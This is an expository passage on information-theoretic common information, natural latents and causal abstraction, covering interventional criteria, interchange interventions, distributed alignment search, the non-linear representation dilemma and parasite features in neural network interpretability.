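Information theorists defined two kinds of "common information" in the 1970s that correspond to the two conditions for a natural latent. Peter Gács and János Körner measured the entropy of the largest redundant variable, V, which is the most information that two people can always agree on without communicating if one sees only X₁ and the other only X₂. Aaron Wyner measured the smallest possible value of I(X₁,X₂;W) among variables W that make X₁ and X₂ conditionally independent. This is roughly how much randomness two separate machines must share to produce X₁ and X₂ with the right joint distribution.

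The mutual information lies between the two. For Gács and Körner's variable V,

I(X₁;X₂) = H(V) + I(X₁;X₂ | V),

so their measure equals the mutual information exactly when V satisfies mediation and is a natural latent. For any variable W that makes the observables independent,

I(X₁,X₂;W) = I(X₁;X₂) + I(W;X₁ | X₂) + I(W;X₂ | X₁).

The last two terms are the redundancy errors that Wentworth and Lorell used for stochastic latents. Wyner's measure therefore exceeds the mutual information by the smallest total redundancy error that an exact mediator can have.

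In the two-chunk example, Gács and Körner's measure is 0 because every combination of signals is possible. The mutual information is 0.531 bits, and Wyner's measure is about 0.873 bits. Wyner's best mediator is a hidden fair bit, and signals a and b are noisy copies of it, each wrong about 5.3 percent of the time. The hidden bit's redundancy errors total 0.342 bits, compared with 0.469 bits for signal a.

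If both redundancy errors of a mediator W are exactly zero, a deterministic natural latent also exists. For every pair of values that can occur together, P(W | x₁) = P(W | x₁, x₂) = P(W | x₂), so X₁ and X₂ each determine the same conditional distribution of W, denoted V. The observables are independent given W, and they remain independent given both W and V because V is a function of X₁. Since W gives no further information about the observables once V is known, they are also independent given V alone. This settles the exact case of Wentworth and Lorell's conjecture about stochastic and deterministic latents, but not how the errors compare when they are small.

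A natural latent does not determine how variables respond to intervention. If two signals a and b always agree, their common value is an exact natural latent, whichever signal is the cause. If a causes b, setting a to 1 makes b equal to 1. If b causes a, setting a to 1 doesn't change b, so the signals disagree half the time. Similarly, heating one half of a gas leaves the two halves at different temperatures until they settle. Conversely, the ordinary two-chunk model with an arrow from a to b is a constructive abstraction, but no exact natural latent exists over its two chunks.

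### Putting interventions into the criterion

Wentworth's interventional criterion combines his original condition with interventional consistency. Let S and T be sets of chunks that are all far apart. For every setting x of the chunks in T, it requires

P(X_S, H_S | do(X_T = x)) = P(H_S | do(H_T = f(x))) ∏ P(Xᵢ | Hᵢ),

with the product running over S. If T is empty, this is the system form of the original criterion. Adding up the probabilities of all the details X_S gives

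P(H_S | do(X_T = x)) = P(H_S | do(H_T = f(x))),

which is interventional consistency between distant chunks. The condition also requires the details of each chunk in S to keep their usual relation to its summary after a distant intervention.

The empty summary in the drug example fails this test, because the two treatments have different effects. The test also distinguishes the sorting function that only receives the numbers 1, 2 and 3 from a function that always returns 1, 2, 3, because an intervention can supply a different list.

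Wentworth considers the condition too strong for many physical systems. A fluid model, for example, can't be expected to work if someone pushes all the molecules in a small region into one corner. He therefore gives a weaker version, in which the intervention draws the low-level state at random from those with the chosen summary. The intervention can also draw from another distribution, to represent the equipment that carries it out.

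Sampling makes the fluid model reasonable again, but the drug example then also satisfies the condition. Half of all patients receive the drug, so intervening on the empty summary amounts to assigning the drug by coin toss. Survival is then ½ × 65 + ½ × 35 = 50 percent, the same as without the intervention. The sampled condition therefore holds even though the choice of treatment changes survival by 30 points. Xia and Bareinboim's lottery gives a consistent answer for total cholesterol in the same way.

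The philosopher James Woodward's notion of conditional irrelevance avoids sampling. The details of X are conditionally irrelevant to Y if the summary makes a difference to Y, but further interventions on the details that leave the summary unchanged do not. The second part amounts to

P(Y | do(x)) = P(Y | do(x′)) whenever f(x) = f(x′).

This criterion takes the conclusion of the argument about unconfounded causes as its definition. In Chalupka and colleagues' terms, it holds when states with the same summary always belong to the same causal class. A model that meets it can leave out the vertical bar, which the observational criterion requires. Like closure, it depends on the choice of Y. In the copied-bit example, if r causes s, the details of chunk A are irrelevant to the signal b but relevant to chunk B as a whole.

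Woodward treats this as one of several standards for choosing variables. Another is proportionality, which is how informative a causal claim is about when the effect will and won't occur. Kinney and Lombrozo (2024), in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, point out that for Yablo's pecking bird, a variable that also separates scarlet from other reds is just as proportional as one that doesn't. Only a preference for compression favours the coarser variable. Minimality plays the same role for sufficient statistics. In Kinney and Lombrozo's experiments with 2,364 participants, people preferred compressed causal claims and were more willing to lose information that was irrelevant to the decision at hand.

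### Independence that doesn't depend on the numbers

In 2024 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed factored space models as an alternative to causal graphs. Every variable in such a model is a function of a set of independent factors. These models can easily include summaries, which are functions of the details, whereas the usual rules linking causal graphs to independence do not handle such deterministic relations well. Two variables are structurally independent given a third if they are independent given it whatever the factors' probabilities are.

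In the two-chunk example, the factors are the coins for a, r and s and the error in copying a. The private bit r is independent of chunk B given a, however biased those coins are, so this independence is structural. In the drug example, the independence of treatment and survival is not structural, because it disappears if doctors treat 90 percent of severe cases instead of 80. Survival is then 49 percent with the drug and 54 percent without it.

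If Wentworth's criterion holds structurally, it constrains the effects of interventions even when X and Y are confounded, provided that every value of X can occur whatever values the background factors in the equation for Y take. When those factors are fixed at one combination and the rest are left random, Y is a function of X alone. If Y is independent of X given f(X), two values of X with the same summary must then produce the same Y. This is true for each combination, so interventions on X with equal summaries have the same effect on Y in every context, as the abstract invariance condition requires.

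The example with the fair coin U fails the structural criterion, because Y depends on X as soon as the coin is biased. But the criterion also excludes some good causal models. The barometer-like bit r has no effect on b, and a model that drops r still makes correct high-level predictions about interventions, yet r is informative about b for almost every choice of probabilities. A modeller must also choose the factors, because a single joint distribution doesn't determine them. An arrow in either direction between the two signals fits the same probabilities, but each direction gives a different list of factors.

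### Average errors and worst cases

The exact implications don't carry over automatically to approximate models, because the theories measure errors differently. The information that a summary misses is an average,

I(X;Y | f(X)) = Σ P(x) KL[P(Y | x) ‖ P(Y | f(x))],

so states that rarely occur contribute very little to it. Suppose that only one in 10,000 people with a total cholesterol of 1 has high L rather than high H. Among these people, knowing which kind is high provides only about 0.0002 bits about heart disease on average. But the two ways of setting the total to 1 have the same effects as before, so the worst-case error is still at least 0.35.

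A bound on the average does limit the worst case if no state is too rare. Suppose that X causes Y without confounding and that the summary misses ε bits. The term for a particular state x can't exceed ε, so its divergence is at most ε/P(x). A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, then implies that the effect of do(x) on the probability of any event differs from the summary's forecast by at most

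√(0.35 ε / P(x)).

This guarantee requires a very small ε for large systems. If X consists of 20 fair coin flips, each state has a probability of about one in a million, and ε must be less than three ten-billionths of a bit to guarantee that no forecast is off by more than 0.01. The errors of natural latents are also averages, so a latent can be almost perfectly redundant in ordinary data and still be unrecoverable in a rare state that someone deliberately brings about.

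When states with similar effects share a group, one could require every state's effect to be close to the group's average, or only require this on average. Huang and colleagues propose a standard between these extremes, in which any subset that makes up more than a fraction ε of the group must have an average effect within ε of the whole group's. Results from graph theory guarantee that groupings of roughly this kind exist, apart from a small share of pairs of groups, when there are enough states and the effects are spread evenly enough. The standard suits policies that affect many states at once, but it does not protect against someone who targets a single state.

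### Which implies which

In the table, "the criterion" means independence given a summary, in its exact form.

| Starting point | Conclusion | Does it follow? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Closure | Yes | A forecast of Y also gives a forecast of any summary of Y |
| Closure | Criterion | No | Copied-bit example |
| Criterion | Equal summaries have equal effects | Only under extra assumptions, such as no confounding and every value of X possible | Drug example |
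| Criterion without confounding | Equal effects in every context | No | Bit compared with a fair coin |
| Structural criterion | Equal effects in every context | Yes, if X can vary freely while the factors behind Y stay fixed | Fix those factors one combination at a time |
| Constructive abstraction | Criterion | No, unless there is no confounding and the model keeps Y in full | Copied-bit example |
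| Constructive abstraction | Closure | Not with common causes | Bit that records the copying error |
| Exact natural latent | Criterion, in both directions | Yes | The latent is the minimal summary of each observable |
| Criterion | Exact natural latent | Only if the two minimal summaries determine each other | Noisy signals, with an error of 0.469 bits |
| Exact natural latent | Interventional consistency | No | Identical signals with the arrow reversed |
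| Constructive abstraction | Exact natural latent | No | Noisy signals |
| Wentworth's interventional criterion, without sampling | Criterion and consistency between distant chunks | Yes | Leave T empty, or add up over the details |

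## How much depends on the choice of variables

All the implications in that table assume that the system is already divided into variables. Dividing the same system differently can change which summaries are adequate and whether a natural latent exists.

Two particles of equal mass lie on a line, always on the same side of the origin. The side is left or right with equal probability, and the particles' distances from the origin are independent and uniformly distributed between 1 and 2 metres. Either position, X₁ or X₂, is enough to determine the side, and the positions are independent given the side. The side is therefore an exact natural latent over the two positions.

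A physicist might prefer to describe the pair by its centre of mass, M = (X₁ + X₂)/2, and its separation, D = X₁ − X₂. This description contains the same information, since X₁ = M + D/2 and X₂ = M − D/2. The centre of mass still reveals the side, but the separation doesn't, because it is equally likely to be positive or negative on either side. M and D depend on each other, because the particles can't be far apart if their centre is close to 1 or 2 metres from the origin. But no quantity except a constant can be determined exactly from M alone and also from D alone, so no exact natural latent exists over them.

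| | Positions X₁ and X₂ | Centre M and separation D |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 0.44 bits |
| Uncertainty about the side given the first variable | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainty about the side given the second variable | 0 | 1 bit |
| Exact natural latent | the side | none |
| Smallest summary of the first variable for predicting the second | the side | distance of M from the nearer of −1.5 and 1.5 metres |

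Independence given a summary is just as sensitive to the choice of variables. The smallest summary of X₁ keeps only the side when the variables are the positions, but the smallest summary of M discards the side when the variables are M and D.

Closure over time is more robust, because rewriting the whole state in other variables changes neither of the forecasts it compares. Exact transformations are robust too, as long as the interventions are also rewritten. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that a one-to-one translation between two sets of variables is an exact transformation, so an abstraction of the original model carries over to the rewritten one. But exactness doesn't determine where in the low-level model each high-level variable is. Constructive abstraction does, by matching each high-level variable to a group of low-level variables, but the translation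 can split these groups. For example, a high-level variable that depends only on X₁ depends on both M and D once the model is rewritten in those variables.

### Does locality fix the variables?

Erik Jenner and his co-authors raised this problem in a review of Wentworth's programme. Wentworth replied that the local causal structure of the universe gives a strongly preferred way to divide it into variables. He argued that it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five patches of spacetime that are far apart, and that an agent's senses don't mix them either. There are still different ways to describe each patch, but the choice between them doesn't matter for natural abstraction. Relabelling the states of X₁ alone, for example, changes no mutual information or conditional entropy.

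Physicists have met the same difficulty in dividing a quantum state into branches that behave classically. Jess Riedel, who works on this problem, wrote that he and several others also use spatial locality to choose the variables. They want a division that stays the same under changes to the description within each patch of space, but not necessarily under changes that mix different regions.

Jenner doubted that all reasonable changes of description work patch by patch. For example, it seemed very reasonable to him to describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, but the centre of mass depends on every particle. He also pointed out that many small local changes can add up to a large one if the neighbourhoods overlap.

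For example, take a row of twenty bits that are all copies of one fair coin flip, so the flip can be read from any of them. Now replace each bit except the first with a record of whether it differs from its left neighbour. Each new variable depends on at most two adjacent bits, but only the first now contains the flip, and the other nineteen are always 0. Wentworth could exclude this example by requiring the translation back to the original bits to be local too, since recovering the twentieth bit takes all twenty new variables. But that rule would also exclude the centre of mass, and Wentworth would then have to explain why physicists find that variable so useful.

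Locality is probably enough to settle what counts as a variable in a gas or a gear. It helps less with a text or the inside of a neural network, where positions in space have little to do with which quantities belong together.

### Sensors and goals

Even if physics fixes the variables, two observers may need different summaries of them. In a conversation with Wentworth, one critic argued that pressure is a useful abstraction for people because they care about large-scale patterns. Someone who cared only about the position of one molecule would want to divide the states of the gas differently, since pressure gives almost no information about where that molecule is.

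Wentworth replied that people don't get to choose which large-scale states they can track. Because molecular motion is chaotic, someone who hasn't measured the gas with extreme precision can't predict the molecule's position much later any better than they could from the pressure, volume and temperature. So the usual variables remain an adequate summary even for the person who cares about one molecule. The critic answered, and Wentworth agreed, that this makes abstractions depend on the observer's senses instead, since a being with much sharper senses would need a different summary.

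He doubted that this would matter much for very capable agents. In some games, players learn only near the end what counts as winning, so until then they do best by gathering resources and information useful for many goals. Wentworth thinks such situations favour general intelligence, including the ability to pick up almost any natural abstraction when it becomes relevant. People can't see infrared light, for instance, but they built thermal cameras. On this view, different senses and goals give two agents different starting points, and the differences shrink as the agents become more capable. That is plausible, but neither of them estimated how fast the differences shrink.

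Another critic described two programs with the same senses and abilities but different goals. Both see a board of 6 × 6 pixels and can flip pixels between black and white. Program A scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white one in the bottom half. Program B scores for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the central 4 × 4 square. If both programs have to be short, A will probably contain a concept of the top half and B a concept of the rim.

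Defenders answered that if both programs play on one board, each has to predict the other's moves, so both have a use for all four regions. They also pointed out that, in Wentworth's view, the environment provides a discrete set of natural abstractions, and weaker agents use only some of them. He claims that doing without natural abstractions would take enormous amounts of computation or data.

The game is also a poor test of natural latents. If the starting colours are random and independent, no part of the board carries information about another, so there is nothing for a natural latent to capture. The regions come entirely from the scoring rules. The game does show that agents use concepts that aren't natural latents, and that a shared environment alone doesn't guarantee shared concepts.

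### Swapping the carry

The neurons of a neural network are an obvious choice of variables, but concepts are often spread over overlapping groups of neurons. Researchers therefore usually start with a high-level algorithm and search the network for variables that match it.

Their basic tool is the interchange intervention. It moves part of the network's internal state from one input to another and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, use the example of adding two-digit numbers. The algorithm adds the ones digits, records a carry of 1 if they come to more than 9, and adds the carry to the tens digits. Testing whether a certain group of activations holds the carry takes five steps:

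1. Choose a base input, 27 + 64, and a source input, 18 + 11. The base has a carry of 1, because 7 + 4 = 11, and the source has a carry of 0, because 8 + 1 = 9.
2. Run the algorithm on the base but use the source's carry. The tens digits then come to 8 instead of 9, so the answer is 81 instead of 91.
3. Run the network on the source and record the activations in the group.
4. Run the network on the base, overwrite those activations with the recorded ones, and let the network finish.
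5. Compare the network's answer with 81.

An answer of 91 would suggest that the group doesn't hold the carry, while 29 would suggest that it holds the whole sum. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

If all digits are equally likely, the baseline for this figure is 50.5 percent, the score that a swap with no effect would get in a network that always adds correctly. A carry occurs in 45 percent of sums, so two random sums have the same carry 50.5 percent of the time, and in those cases the algorithm predicts no change.

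The test is convenient because the inputs provide matching values on both levels, so nobody has to specify which activations stand for a carry of 1 and which for a carry of 0. But the test compares only final answers, so even a perfect score doesn't establish a constructive abstraction. If the algorithm had an extra step that never affected the answer, the test wouldn't reveal that the network lacks that step. The test also uses only activations that real inputs can produce, while Beckers and Halpern's strong abstraction covers every setting that has a high-level counterpart.

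### Searching for the right coordinates

Suppose a layer has two neurons, h₁ = c + d and h₂ = c − d, where c is the variable we want to transfer and d is another variable. The base has c = 1 and d = 3, so its activations are (4, −2). The source has c = 0 and d = 5, so its activations are (5, −5). Replacing only the base's first activation with the source's gives (5, −2), which corresponds to c = 1.5 and d = 3.5. Both variables have changed, but neither has taken its source value. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one coordinate proportional to c and another to d. Replacing only the first of these coordinates gives activations of (3, −3), which correspond to c = 0 from the source and d = 3 from the base.

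Distributed alignment search, a method from Atticus Geiger and others, automates the choice of axes. It uses an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. In the standard version, φ is a rotation. Researchers decide in advance how many coordinates should stand for the high-level variable. For each pair of inputs, the method applies φ to both sets of activations, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, applies φ⁻¹, and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts φ by gradient descent to bring the network's answers closer to the algorithm's, while keeping the network fixed. The final score comes from pairs not used for training.

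Sutter and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that solves 99.1 percent of two-digit additions. Earlier work with rotations had failed to find the carry in this model. When Sutter and colleagues let the search also stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates, they found a plane in which swapping a single coordinate changed the answers much as the algorithm predicts.

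They then deleted that plane from the activations, and the model still solved 98.8 percent of the additions. When they deleted random planes from the same layer instead, it solved an average of 99.12 percent, give or take 0.13. So deleting the plane that supposedly holds the carry did only slightly more damage than deleting a random one. Networks sometimes compensate for missing parts, so this doesn't prove that the plane is unused, but it makes it unlikely that the search found where Llama normally stores the carry.

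Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, tests a hypothesis by making only the swaps that should not matter if the hypothesis is true. For the carry, it would replace the activations for 27 + 64 with those for another sum that has a carry, such as 38 + 45, and check that the answer is still 91. Like Xia and Bareinboim's lottery, this redraws the details while keeping the summary. Causal scrubbing can also feed different inputs along different paths through the network, which allows more precise hypotheses. In its usual form, it compares the network's average performance before and after the swaps, so errors on different inputs can cancel out. Also, the hypothesis that every detail of the input matters at every step always passes, because it permits no swaps.

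### Any algorithm in any network

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires φ to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any invertible function of a layer's activations. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
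- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each step of the algorithm a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

They show that, if one ignores rounding, the second assumption almost certainly holds before training for transformers, the usual architecture of language models. The third assumption can fail in principle, but other researchers have found that in practice language models can produce nearly all their outputs.

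The proof uses φ as a lookup table. Since different inputs give different activations, φ can rewrite a layer so that each coordinate alone identifies the entire input. This is possible because a coordinate can be any real number, while there are only countably many inputs. The coordinate assigned to the carry then determines the carry, along with everything else about the input.

Swapping that coordinate produces a combination that never occurs naturally, with one coordinate identifying 18 + 11 and the others identifying 27 + 64. The definition doesn't specify where φ⁻¹ sends such combinations, so φ⁻¹ can send this one to any unused activations that make the network answer 81. The third assumption ensures that some exist. The same trick works for every other pair of inputs and every other algorithm. The match is perfect, but the step that combines the carry with the rest of the sum happens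 in φ.

Because of the fifth assumption, the theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, which Sutter and colleagues tested by experiment. In one task, a language model has to complete a story such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm checks which name appears again as the giver and outputs the other one. The experiment used Pythia models, which were published at many stages of training. Of the four sizes tested, only the two largest, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet with non-linear maps, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of all four sizes.

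The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage. Linear maps came close to that only once the model had finished training. The flexible map was trained on two passes through a million interventions. For the smallest untrained model, the map's error stayed flat for thousands of steps of its training and then fell abruptly. The map therefore seems to have learned the task itself, with the untrained network mainly supplying distinct codes for the inputs.

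In the most telling experiment, Sutter and colleagues used small networks that evaluate "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", where P, Q and R record whether certain pairs of vectors are equal. One algorithm computes the two brackets first, while the other computes "P or R" and combines the result with Q. The researchers trained one network for each algorithm, to use it in the second layer, and then tested both networks for both algorithms.

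| Algorithm the network learned | Accuracy for that algorithm, linear map | Accuracy for the other algorithm, linear map | Accuracy for the other algorithm, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two "and" steps, then "or" | about 1 | about 0.75 | close to 1 |
| One "or" step, then "and" | about 1 | about 0.65 | about 1 |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm in both networks, while non-linear maps also accepted the wrong one. But in a task of judging whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal, an algorithm that first copies one of the vectors scored only about 50 percent with every kind of map. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but gradient descent may not find it.

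### New inputs and simpler maps

φ can act as a lookup table, so an obvious test is to try it on inputs it has never seen. In the story task, the training and test sentences differed but used the same names. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with new names in the test. The untrained network now failed, even with complex maps, while the trained network still matched perfectly with a non-linear map and fairly well with a linear one. They describe this result broadly as a failure to generalise, although only the untrained network failed.

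But testing on new inputs doesn't always expose a false match. The small networks receive random vectors, so almost every test input is new. Non-linear maps still scored over 80 percent on untrained networks in the task with two pairs, and they matched the wrong algorithm in the "and"/"or" task. A map, like a network, can learn a general rule for producing the right answers, so success on new inputs doesn't show whether the map or the network follows the rule.

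The other response is to allow only linear maps. This worked for the "and"/"or" networks, but there is growing evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly. For example, language models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle. A linear search can miss such a concept, while an unrestricted search will find it even if it isn't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, and advise choosing case by case.

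*Parasite Features* showed that linear maps can also invent variables. Suppose one direction in a layer carries a signal g for the gender of a sentence's subject, and another carries a signal n that makes the next verb singular or plural. English verbs don't agree with gender, and the network never uses g to choose the verb. Now describe the layer with the coordinates g and n − kg, for some number k. If we replace the base's g with the source's and keep the second coordinate fixed, n has to change by

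k(g_source − g_base).

With a large enough k, replacing a man with a woman makes the verb plural. This link comes from the choice of coordinates, not from a rule in the network, just as using the centre of mass as a coordinate links two particles that may be unrelated.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can produce one whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough. They trained a map for the imaginary gender rule on Pythia-1b, which follows ordinary English agreement rules, and the swaps strongly changed the verbs.

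The carry in Llama appears to be another case. In the plane the search found, one direction separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and the perpendicular direction adds or subtracts 10. With a different map, the same carry signal could add or subtract other numbers, which would make no sense if the direction were part of ordinary addition. For comparison, the researchers also trained a map on a rule the language model does follow, agreement between a verb and its singular or plural subject. For that rule, the direction that separated the inputs also controlled the output.

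Limiting the size of a linear map would help, because it limits k. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), which compares networks through simplified versions of their layers, allows only linear maps that can't lengthen any vector. But a rotation never lengthens a vector, so this limit wouldn't rule out every parasite. Deleting the supposed variable, as in the test on Llama, and checking whether the same signal can control unrelated outputs both seem more informative than high accuracy alone.

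### What tests of natural abstraction have measured

There is much less experimental work on natural abstraction. Wentworth ran what he called relatively simple checks on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. These checks were about information at a distance rather than redundancy or minimal latents, so they bear on his first criterion but not directly on natural latents. Jenner and his co-authors were worried that there had been no major experiments almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. Wentworth answered that, for the details he was still working out, it is hard to tell whether an experiment measures the right thing.

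Most of the other evidence comes from comparing separately trained networks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* includes five training runs of the same Pythia model from different random starting points. One run never learned the story task. Another learned it, but even non-linear maps didn't match the model to the algorithm, perhaps because the maps had trained badly. In the other three runs, non-linear maps matched the model to the algorithm perfectly. This is only weak evidence that separate runs arrive at the same algorithm, since non-linear maps also match networks that can't do the task.

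Finding the same variable in several models isn't conclusive either. Sutter and colleagues found the parasitic gender rule in language models other than Pythia-1b, although presumably none of them follows it. Those models share signals for gender and for the number of the verb. That counts in favour of shared representations of those two features, but it also shows how the same false variable can appear in several models.

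Sceptics of natural abstraction accept that current AI systems have converged to some extent, but they think a simpler explanation is that these systems have similar architectures and learn from photographs, text and code that people made, at the scales people care about. Their agreement may reflect what they have in common rather than anything about the world that every mind would have to discover. Comparing systems with very different data and senses would give better evidence.

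Even then, a shared representation need not be a natural latent. Two networks that learn from the same pair of thermometers might both store the first reading exactly. Their representations would agree perfectly, but the second thermometer leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty about the first, so the stored reading isn't redundant. A comparison can also miss a natural latent that both networks contain. The translation theorem guarantees a function that recovers the latent, but that function may not be linear. For example, a network could represent "hot" by activating exactly one of two neurons, and no linear function of the two neurons would recover that.

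A direct test would divide the environment, rather than the network, into two parts and measure the redundancy and mediation errors of whatever the network has stored. Agreement between networks would be a consequence to check afterwards.

### Information that nobody can read

Such a test would still treat all one-to-one encodings of a latent as equivalent. Jenner and his co-authors objected that Wentworth's theorems leave out how a mind encodes its abstractions, and Wentworth agreed completely. One-way functions show how much this omission can matter, because they are easy to calculate but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse.

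A standard candidate takes a large prime number p and a suitable number g, and replaces x with the remainder when gˣ is divided by p. With p = 11 and g = 2, the numbers from 1 to 10 become 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1. No two numbers share a code, so the code keeps all the information about x. This example is small enough to reverse by listing every number with its code. But if p is well chosen and has two thousand binary digits, calculating the code takes only a few thousand multiplications, while no known method lets an ordinary computer recover x in a reasonable time.

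If x is a natural latent, its code is one too, with exactly the same errors, and if x is a minimal sufficient summary, so is the code. An unrestricted alignment map could include the reverse function, so under causal abstraction a network that stores the code would count as storing x. Mutual information and entropy don't depend on how long it takes to compute one variable from another. One commenter on Jenner's review therefore urged the programme to draw more on learning theory, which studies what a learner can find with limited data and computing time.

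A practical network that stored only the code couldn't calculate with x any more than its researchers could, so a network that needs x for arithmetic or planning must keep it in a more accessible form. But it could use the code alone to recognise that two situations have the same x, just as computers check passwords by storing a scrambled version and comparing it with the scrambled version of whatever the user types. The network would then contain x in full by every criterion based on information, but its researchers would have no feasible way to find out what x is.
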